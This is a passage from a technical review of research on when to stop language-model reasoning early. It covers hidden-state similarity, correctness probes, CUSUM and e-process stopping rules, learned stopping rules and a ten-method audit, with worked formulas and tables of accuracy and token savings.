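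Similarity was also linked to steady behaviour in other settings, often more strongly. The correlation was −0.65 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, −0.36 for the smaller Phi-3, and −0.83 for the Llama agent on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. The best layer and step differed each time, so anyone using the signal has to find them again for each model and task. Shared evidence could also explain these correlations.

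Mehta and Datta propose using similarity to decide which questions need more runs or a human reviewer. A classifier that read the hidden states of three unfinished runs predicted which questions would have variable runs with an AUROC of 0.81. But this test seems to have compared only the steadiest fifth of questions with the most variable fifth. With all ten runs, the same method scored 0.97 on those extremes and 0.73 on all the questions, split at the median. It also takes more compute than token entropy because it needs several runs. Even when the runs have converged, Mehta and Datta propose checking the answer separately before stopping them.

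### The ends of several answers

Semantic entropy normally requires a second model to compare the sampled answers. The model that wrote the answers has already computed hidden states for them, so comparing those states would take almost no extra computation. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* tests whether this comparison can detect disagreement between the answers.

The test used 1,000 pairs of answers that contradict each other but end with the same words, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". Their hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.87. A model learns to produce states that help it predict the next token, and the likely next tokens are the same after either sentence. By the end of the answer, the shared words can affect the hidden state more than the one word that differs.

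This matters for methods that turn the similarities into an uncertainty score. One of them puts the cosines between all N answers into a table and computes

U = −Σ (λᵢ/N) log₂(λᵢ/N)

where the λᵢ are the table's eigenvalues, which show how many separate directions the answers spread over. For two answers with cosine c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. Two unrelated states (c = 0) give 1 bit, and two identical ones give 0. At a cosine of 0.87, the shares are 0.935 and 0.065, and U is 0.35 bits. The model has named two different capitals, but the score is much closer to full agreement than to full disagreement.

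A cosine of 0.87 would be less of a problem if answers that agree reliably scored higher still, so error detection is a better test of the method. Over 18 combinations of model and dataset, hidden-state similarity detected errors with an average AUROC of about 0.64. Semantic entropy did slightly worse in the same test (0.61), while a small separate model trained to recognise whether two answers to a question state the same fact did much better (0.76). The small model learned from answers marked right or wrong, whereas the hidden states came from a model trained only to write.

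As with semantic entropy, a mistake the model makes every time still looks like certainty. The trained model gave two sentences naming Paris as the capital of France a similarity of 0.975, and two sentences naming Madrid a similarity of 0.980.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, report a seemingly opposite finding. They sampled ten attempts at each of 1,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B and compared the last-layer hidden states at the token just before the command that boxes the final answer. Pairs of correct attempts were clearly more similar there than pairs with at least one wrong attempt. The average cosine similarity between correct attempts was about 0.84 at this token, compared with about 0.4 in the middle of the reasoning.

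Where the hidden states were read explains much of the difference between the two results. Just before the answer, the hidden state has to contain information about what the model will write next, so attempts that lead to different answers should have different states. At the end of a sentence that closes with the same words in each attempt, that difference is of little use for predicting what comes next. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also found in their own data that the similarities of right and wrong attempts overlapped at the last token of the response. The end of an answer, though convenient, may therefore be one of the worst places to compare hidden states.

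This result still does not show that similarity measures correctness. Two correct attempts at a problem share an answer, while two wrong ones may not, so correct pairs could be more similar merely because they agree. Comparing correct pairs with pairs that share a wrong answer would help separate the effect of correctness from that of agreement.

Easy problems also contribute most of the pairs in which both solutions are correct. Ten attempts at a problem form 36 correct pairs and no wrong ones if nine are right, but one correct pair and 28 wrong ones if only two are right. Solutions to easy problems are probably more alike anyway, so part of the difference in similarity may come from the problems' difficulty.

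Wang, Yuan and colleagues used the pattern to improve training. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for making the hidden states of correct attempts more similar just before the answer. Average accuracy on four competition benchmarks rose from 41.7% to 49.7%. When they rewarded similarity among all attempts, right or wrong, accuracy was 42.6%. Most of the gain therefore depended on using an answer key to choose which states to compare.

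### What a trained probe can pick out

Cosine similarity combines every entry of two hidden states, whatever the entry encodes. A probe is a small classifier that learns which entries matter, from examples that someone has marked as right or wrong. A common form is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, w gives each entry a weight, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. Take the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) again, and suppose now that the second entry is positive when the reasoning is sound. Their cosine is still 0.98. With weights of 0 and 1 and b = 0, the probe gives 0.73 for the first state and 0.27 for the second. Information about correctness can be present in hidden states even if their similarity reveals none of it.

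A probe can also seem to detect errors when it has only learned to recognise length or difficulty, because wrong answers tend to be longer and are more common on hard questions. Kirin (2026) tried to rule out these explanations in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token, and artificial logic questions with the options true, false or unknown.

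In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything before the line with the final answer. Kirin found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion in that text, so the probe might only have detected that conclusion. In the new version, Kirin limited the probe to the first 48 tokens of reasoning and left out answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. Length could not explain the new result, because the probe read the same amount of reasoning each time. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same 48 tokens.

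Question difficulty accounted for much of this advantage. On 1,164 further questions, Kirin built a baseline from the token probabilities and facts about the question, such as the number of steps in its proof. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone had 0.683. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the gain of 0.053 over the baseline had a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so there may be no real gain.

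Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. In 73 such pairs, the probe gave the right answer the higher score 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. This is the best evidence that the hidden states contain information about the course of the reasoning. But that information may be fairly simple, and the probe may mainly have detected rushed reasoning. In a larger group of 237 pairs, it was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer reached a conclusion first, and 52% of the time otherwise.

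The same information was largely visible in the text. A language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 72% of the 73 pairs. The probe's result has also not carried over to other settings so far. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on another version of the Ouro model, neither clearly better than guessing. Kirin also found that once several complete answers were available, adding the early probe to a measure of their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about when to withhold an answer.

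In Mehta and Datta's experiment, linear probes could not predict which runs were correct. The test was hard because few questions had both correct and incorrect runs to compare. The agent got 64 of the questions right in all ten runs and 23 wrong in all ten.

Even a probe trained on correctness may track something else. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to short factual questions, then kept the probe's weights fixed as the conversations continued. When a user just repeated the question, 81 wrong answers stayed wrong, and the probe's score rose for 79 of the 80 distinct questions among them. The score also rose, as one would hope, when a user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, and it fell when a user persuaded the model to abandon a right answer.

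Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks whether an answer persists more closely than whether it is true. The pattern held on questions the probe had not seen in training, and it also appeared in Llama 3 8B after Tran trimmed that model's answers. It did not hold on unseen questions for four other models, so the finding is a warning about particular probes, not a general rule. But anyone who asked Qwen2.5-7B a second time and took the higher score as confirmation would have become more confident in nearly every repeated mistake.

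## Can better stopping rules or combined signals repair the failures?

Most of the stopping rules so far end a trace when a signal passes a fixed threshold. Newer rules follow the signal over time, are trained on several signals at once, or combine several methods by vote. Some lose less accuracy than a simple threshold, but most still need tuning for each model and task, and most can end a trace on a wrong answer that the model would have corrected.

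### Why a threshold fails on new questions

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, measured how badly a stopping rule can do when the questions change. They count a question as lost if the model answers it correctly after its full reasoning but wrongly when a rule stops it early. They tuned rules to lose at most 5% of the questions on one benchmark, then applied them to the same model on another. Rules that cut every trace at a fixed length and rules based on a trained classifier each broke the 5% limit in 18 of 44 moves between benchmarks, losing up to 50.8% and 45.0% of the questions respectively.

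Nearly all of these failures came from moving to a benchmark with longer traces. With Qwen3-8B, a length chosen on GSM8K lost 22.6% of the questions on MATH-500. When the new benchmark had shorter traces, the rules were usually safe but wasted tokens. The fixed lengths saved 6.7% of the tokens on average, while lengths chosen on the new benchmark would have saved 24.3%.

A fixed threshold can fail partly because models differ in their typical entropy and confidence. These signals can also drift within a trace. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* that trial-answer confidence tends to rise as reasoning continues, even in traces that end with a wrong answer. A threshold that separates right from wrong answers early in a trace may therefore accept most wrong answers later.

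Longer traces also give a stopping rule more chances to trigger by mistake. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of ending the trace wrongly, the risk would be about 10% over 10 readings and 63% over 100. Readings from the same trace aren't independent, so the real increase is smaller, but a threshold tuned on short traces can still cause too many wrong stops on long ones.

### Waiting for a lasting drop in entropy

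Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, take a trial answer after each reasoning step and average the entropy of its tokens. They use change-point detection, a set of statistical methods for finding when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. They studied 100 traces about code, mathematics, science and logic, and divided each into two regions. Entropy is high in the uncertainty region, where fewer than 20% of the trial answers are correct, then drops and stays low in the confidence region, where more than 60% are correct. In three models, the drop came 30 to 34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52 to 56% on hard ones.

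The drop in entropy may be less abrupt than the averaged curves from Xu and colleagues suggest. They aligned the traces at the point where each one's entropy fell fastest, which would produce a sharp drop in the average even if entropy only fluctuated randomly. But they also show individual traces with abrupt drops, and their method needs only a difference in typical entropy between the two regions.

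The detection method, known as CUSUM (for cumulative sum), starts with two histograms. One gives the share f₀(H) of readings in the uncertainty region that have entropy H, and the other gives the share f₁(H) in the confidence region. Xu and colleagues estimate both from the 100 traces. For each new reading Hᵢ, the program computes

Zᵢ = log(f₁(Hᵢ) / f₀(Hᵢ))

which is positive when the reading is more typical of the confidence region. It adds this to a running total that can't go below zero:

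Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ)

The trace ends when S reaches a threshold h. If low readings are four times as common in the confidence region as in the uncertainty region, and the reverse is true of high readings, each low reading adds log 4, or 1.39, to S and each high reading subtracts 1.39. With h at 4, three low readings in a row are enough to end the trace, because they raise S from zero to 1.39, 2.77 and then 4.16. A single low reading followed by a high one returns S to zero. Since S can't become negative, a long period of uncertainty doesn't delay the exit once entropy has dropped. CUSUM requires entropy to be low, while EAT's variance rule only requires it to be steady.

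If a trace never left the uncertainty region, CUSUM would take an average of at least e^h readings, or about 55 when h is 4, to end it by mistake. This bound assumes that readings are independent, though Xu and colleagues cite work showing that CUSUM can still detect changes when they aren't. Even a correctly detected change only means that entropy has dropped, and the answer can still be wrong.

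They tested the rule on three models with AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. These are averages over all nine combinations:

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 64.3% | – |
| CUSUM | 63.1% | 10.1% |
| DEER | 59.8% | 9.1% |
| Dynasor | 58.7% | 8.7% |

The paper reports that CUSUM saved 11.1% of tokens, but its token counts give 10.1%. By either figure, CUSUM saved slightly more than the other two rules and lost much less accuracy, so accumulating evidence seems better than acting on a single confident answer or a few matching ones. The saving is still modest, and losing 1.3 points of accuracy for a 10% saving would narrowly miss the strictest standard that Mo and colleagues set for agreement rules, although they used different problems.

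Xu and colleagues also used each trace's final value of S to weight its vote. On AIME 2025, with 64 traces per question, this beat a plain majority vote by 3.33 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. That lead is one question out of 30. S keeps growing while entropy stays low, so a trace stuck in a loop around a wrong answer could get a very large vote.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues propose CoDE-Stop, which tries to end traces that are not making progress as well as those that have reached an answer. Traces that make no progress can use many tokens. With Qwen3-4B on AIME, wrong traces averaged more than 25,000 tokens and correct ones 12,000. The program counts a reading as unstable if 2cₖ − cₖ₋₁ is below 0.55, where cₖ is the current confidence and cₖ₋₁ the previous one. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives 0.5, which is unstable, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 gives 0.9, which is not. The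 program adds up the unstable readings, giving earlier ones more weight, and ends the trace when the total passes a limit. The paper reports savings of 25 to 50%. But the limit is scaled to the average length of reasoning on each benchmark, so anyone using a new set of questions has to measure that length first.

### Betting that an answer will stay the same

In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) wanted a stopping rule that needs no tuning on example questions. Their rule uses an e-process, which measures evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, at each chunk, bets part of it that the signal will be above its own recent average. If the gambler's money reaches a threshold, the program ends the trace and accepts the answer.

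The signal that worked best was answer stability, the number of identical trial answers in a row, counted up to 8 and divided by 8. The program smooths this value and subtracts a slow-moving average of it, which gives the increment φ. If λ is the share of the money the gambler stakes, the evidence E after chunk t is

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜφₜ)

and the trace ends when E reaches 1/α. The user chooses α, and 0.05 gives a limit of 20. Suppose φ is always 0.4 and λ is always 0.5. Each chunk then multiplies the evidence by 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 1.2. After 16 chunks it is 18.5, and after 17 it is 22.2, so the trace ends there. In the actual method, the stake starts at zero and grows as the increments turn out to be positive, up to a maximum of 0.5. With the same constant increments, it would end the trace one chunk later.

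If the signal has no tendency to exceed its average, the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α times the starting amount is then at most α, however many times the program checks. Long traces therefore can't raise the chance of a false alarm above α.

But a false alarm here means reaching the limit when the signal isn't really rising. The guarantee doesn't cover how often the accepted answer is wrong. In the cosine problem, where the model repeated the wrong answer 0 for 27 readings, stability did rise. If we apply the method's formulas to those readings, starting both averages at the first one, the evidence passes 20 at the 18th. The program would have returned 0, and this would not have counted as a false alarm.

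Lee, Han and Kim measured how often this kind of error happens with three models and four sets of mathematics problems. With α at 0.1, the rule stopped 25.6% of all traces on a wrong answer when the full trace would have ended with the right one. With α at 0.01, the figure was still 13.5%. The share of questions lost can also vary widely when α stays the same. With α at 0.1, it ranged from 16.0% to 40.8% across combinations of model and dataset.

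Even the guarantee about the signal is weak in practice. The slow average lags behind a signal that drifts upwards, so φ can be positive on average, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Lee, Han and Kim give a second bound that allows for this by multiplying α by a constant. They measured constants from 158 to 1,118 for accepting an answer. Even with α at 0.01, these constants put the bound above 1, so it places no limit on the probability.

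Answer stability worked best here, although Mo and colleagues found no acceptable rule based on agreement. One reason is that an e-process responds to a rising signal. Entropy and confidence often level off near their best values, so they stop exceeding their averages and add little evidence. Stability starts low and climbs as the answer repeats. Lee, Han and Kim also measured confidence differently from DEER, averaging probabilities over the reasoning chunk instead of the trial answer, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that trial-answer confidence beats agreement.

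The two studies also measure success differently. Lee, Han and Kim compared the accuracy of several rules at the same token budget, while Mo and colleagues required a rule to stay close to the accuracy of full reasoning. When the e-process could stop only to accept an answer, not to abandon a question, it scored 56.7% with half the tokens. That was more than any other rule scored, but far below the 72.6% of full traces. Compared with full traces, it lost 3.6 points when it saved at least 20% of the tokens and 8.9 points when it saved at least 30%. Mo and colleagues allowed losses of 2 and 3.5 points for those savings, so this rule would have failed by their standards too.

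### Learning a rule and limiting what it loses

Dong and colleagues limit the share of questions lost, which is the outcome users care about. They test each candidate rule on questions with known answers and accept it only if it loses so few that a true loss rate above 5% would be unlikely. A rule that loses 5% of all questions has a 4.8% chance of losing none out of 59, so losing none of 59 is just enough to accept a rule with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the test questions, so it failed when the benchmark changed. Testing the rules again on part of the new benchmark brought the average loss back under 5% in all 44 cases.

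Their learned rule, LearnStop, is a logistic regression on eight features, including the number of tokens so far, the confidence and entropy of the trial answer, how long that answer has persisted, and how often the trace contains words such as "wait". It is trained to predict whether stopping would give a wrong answer where the full trace would give a correct one, rather than whether the trial answer is correct. The two labels differ when both the trial answer and the full trace's answer are wrong, because stopping then saves tokens without reducing accuracy.

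Dong and colleagues compared LearnStop with rules that use a single score, such as confidence or answer agreement, and with a fixed length for all traces. They tested 15 combinations of model and benchmark, including these four:

| Model and benchmark | Best single score: tokens saved | Fixed length: tokens saved | LearnStop: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 38.5% | 33.6% | 50.6% |
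| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 8.1% | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 6.1% | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 25.6% | 33.4% | 19.2% |

LearnStop saved more than the single scores in 13 of the 15 combinations. More surprisingly, the single scores also saved less than stopping at a fixed length in 13. A score that is sometimes high for a wrong answer needs a very strict threshold to keep losses under 5%, so it rarely stops a trace early. Stopping at a fixed length needs no signal, which makes it a harder baseline to beat than full reasoning.

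Combining signals helped most when Qwen3 models solved mathematics problems. On these problems, LearnStop saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more tokens than stopping at a fixed length, though its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of full reasoning. Removing the confidence features cut its saving by 9.7 points. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, removing the same features increased the saving for all four models, and the fixed length did better on average. The models answered 18 to 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrongly even with full reasoning. Stopping at a fixed length saves tokens on those questions without lowering accuracy, because the models would have got them wrong anyway.

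Which stopping method saves more can also depend on which answer is used to represent full reasoning. Dong and colleagues mostly used a short answer that they prompted the model to give at the end of its trace. But on GSM8K, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ended their traces after fewer than 200 tokens on average and worked out much of the solution in the response that followed. Their prompted answers were 6 and 13 points less accurate than their own responses. For the Qwen-based model, stopping at a fixed length saved 16.5% and LearnStop saved 8.2% when the prompted answer was the reference. When the model's own response was the reference, the fixed length saved 9.4% and LearnStop saved 19.6%.

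These figures assume that the program can take a trial answer without paying to process the trace again. With repeated input priced at a quarter of output, LearnStop did worse than stopping at a fixed length in every combination, because it usually takes 14 readings per trace.

Another option is to train the reasoning model itself. *Settle* records trial answers throughout finished traces and trains the model to end its reasoning once the answer has stopped changing for good. After this training, Qwen3-4B used 39.9% fewer tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. The training labels depend only on whether the model's answers match each other, so the model also learns to stop on a wrong answer that it would never have corrected.

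In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) trained four models only to predict their own confidence in trial answers, with no reward for brevity and no stopping rule. The models used 10 to 19% fewer tokens on average, and their average accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +1.1 points. Randomly shuffling the confidence labels shrank or eliminated the saving, which suggests that the confidence values themselves mattered.

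### An audit of ten methods

In the broadest comparison so far, Nguyen and colleagues tested ten early-exit methods on five reasoning models and eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and factual questions. They stored one full trace for each run of a question and replayed it to every method, counting the tokens used by all trial answers and other checks. They retrained two methods, Terminator and Thought Calibration, and mostly ran the others at default settings.

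They also computed a hindsight oracle, which tries several trace lengths for each question and uses the answer key to pick the shortest one that gives a correct answer. These are the average accuracies in mathematics and science:

| Method | What it mainly reads | Gemma 4 E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight oracle | Answer key | 70.1% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 85.8% |
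| Full traces | – | 59.0% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| No reasoning | – | 29.7% | 38.1% | 46.9% | 51.3% | 29.7% |
| Statistical Early Exit | Uncertainty statistics | 59.0% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 84.1% | 74.9% |
| EntroCut | Entropy | 57.4% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 70.9% |
| DEER | Trial-answer confidence | 57.3% | 77.3% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| PUMA | Redundancy and trial answers | 56.4% | 79.9% | 65.1% | 78.4% | 72.0% |
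| Answer Convergence | Answer agreement | 57.7% | 74.1% | 65.6% | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| Dynasor | Answer agreement | 56.3% | 70.9% | 51.9% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| DTSR-1 | Model's view of whether it has reasoned enough | 58.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 51.7% |
| CoDE-Stop | Changes in confidence | 57.1% | 60.1% | 53.2% | 59.0% | 50.4% |
| Thought Calibration | Hidden states | 49.3% | 66.1% | 30.8% | 51.9% | 55.3% |
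| Terminator | Hidden states | 30.2% | 45.0% | 57.2% | 63.3% | 28.6% |
| Vote among methods | Their stopping decisions | 45.8% | 78.2% | 69.7% | 74.7% | 70.6% |

Results for the same method differ greatly between models. On Gemma, eight of the ten methods came within 3 points of full reasoning. On Qwen3.5-4B, DEER lost 11.6 points and PUMA lost 15.1, and Thought Calibration did worse than not reasoning at all. Statistical Early Exit kept its accuracy but was not much more efficient than full reasoning. CoDE-Stop's heavy losses may come partly from its default settings, since one of its limits is rescaled for each benchmark in the original paper.

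Nguyen and colleagues combine accuracy and token use in a score that multiplies two fractions. The first is the share of the accuracy gap between no reasoning and the oracle that a method closes, and the second is the oracle's token count divided by the method's. A method that closes half the gap with twice the oracle's tokens would score 0.25. The best scores in mathematics and science ranged from 0.207 to 0.406, depending on the model.

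That gap overstates how much a better stopping rule could gain, because the oracle counts as correct if any of its attempts is correct, even by luck. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guessed at random at three lengths would give the oracle a correct answer 87.5% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues note that the oracle depends on which lengths and sampled answers it can choose from. Comparing a method with full reasoning doesn't have this problem.

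Voting did not repair the individual methods. The program ended a trace when a large enough share of the methods recommended stopping. This gave the best efficiency score in mathematics and science on two of the five models, but on every model at least one single method was more accurate. On Gemma, the vote scored only 45.8%. One likely reason is that many of the methods use the same trial answer at each point. If that answer is confident but wrong, several methods tend to be wrong together, as successive readings of one trace are. LearnStop did better because it learned how much to weight each signal for a particular model and task, while the vote counted every method equally.

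Early exit was less useful for programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, EntroCut lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 53.0% to 38.5%, and DEER lowered it to 44.5%. A program begins with predictable lines, such as imports and a function name, so it is hard to tell from the first tokens of a trial answer whether the program will work. Nguyen and colleagues made trial answers five times as long for code. They left Dynasor, PUMA and Answer Convergence out of the main coding comparison because those methods need to compare complete programs of roughly 600 tokens each.

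On factual questions from TruthfulQA and HaluEval, full reasoning raised accuracy by only 3 to 8 points over no reasoning, so stopping rules had little gain to preserve. Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.5% with DEER, below its scores with full reasoning (56.9%) and no reasoning (52.4%). But stopping early with the same rule raised R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 54.0% to 56.5%.

More reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues took every correct answer that one method produced and checked the answers other methods produced later in the same trace. For GPT-OSS 20B, 0.8% of the later answers were wrong on AIME 2026 and 13.3% were wrong on GPQA-Diamond. For R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval, 20.6% were wrong.

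Some of these reversals happen by chance, because the model samples each answer. To allow for this, researchers drew eight answers at each of many random points in a trace. The drops in accuracy from earlier to later points were on average 1.2 percentage points larger than sampling noise would explain. The effect is therefore real but small, and stopping too early was still the most common cause of failure for most methods.

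Stopping early can also leave a correct answer with less support. A judge model scored how well the remaining reasoning justified the final answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. Correct answers by Qwen3.5-9B on TruthfulQA averaged 93.7 with full traces and 66.7 with DEER. Forcing an exit may also move the reasoning into the answer instead of ending it. After early exits, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers contained words such as "wait" or other signs that it was still reasoning, while GPT-OSS 20B's almost never did, though searching for such words is a crude test.

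### Why DEER's results disagree

DEER passed the preregistered test by Mo and colleagues but lost accuracy on every model in the audit's mathematics and science tests. Other studies disagree just as much:

| Study | Model and task | Change in accuracy with DEER | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Two models, competition mathematics | −0.3 points | 28% |
| *Settle* | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +0.9 points | 24% |
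| Xu and colleagues | Three models, mathematics and science | −4.6 points | 9% |
| Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −10.0 points | 75% |
| Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues | Nemotron-Nano-8B, HumanEval | −42.6 points | 86% |
| Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B, AIME 2025 | 0.0 points | 0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics and science | −11.6 points | – |

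Part of the disagreement comes from the threshold. Mo and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, and DEER failed their test at 0.95 but passed at a stricter setting. Nguyen and colleagues used the default settings. They also tested newer models, included science questions, and limited trial answers to 20 tokens except on programming tasks. Any of these differences could have added to the losses.

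But default settings don't always do harm. In *Settle*, DEER saved about a quarter of the tokens at its defaults, and accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.8%. It rose because unfinished traces were counted as wrong, and stopping early leaves fewer of them. Full traces scored 95.2% when those that hit the token limit also had to give an answer, about 0.4 points more than DEER.

How often the rule stops a trace also matters. In the tests by Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, DEER lost nothing on GPT-OSS 20B's mathematics because it hardly ever stopped a trace. In the audit it lost 5.1 points in mathematics and science with the same model, so it must have stopped more often there. On HumanEval it stopped too early, ending Nemotron's traces after an average of 511 tokens instead of 3,600, probably because the opening lines of a program are easy to predict. With the audit's longer trial answers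 for code, DEER stayed within 2 points of full reasoning on three of the five models.

The preregistered test therefore shows that trial-answer confidence can work well for competition mathematics with a suitable threshold. The audit shows how much accuracy an engineer can lose by using the default settings on a new model without checking them.
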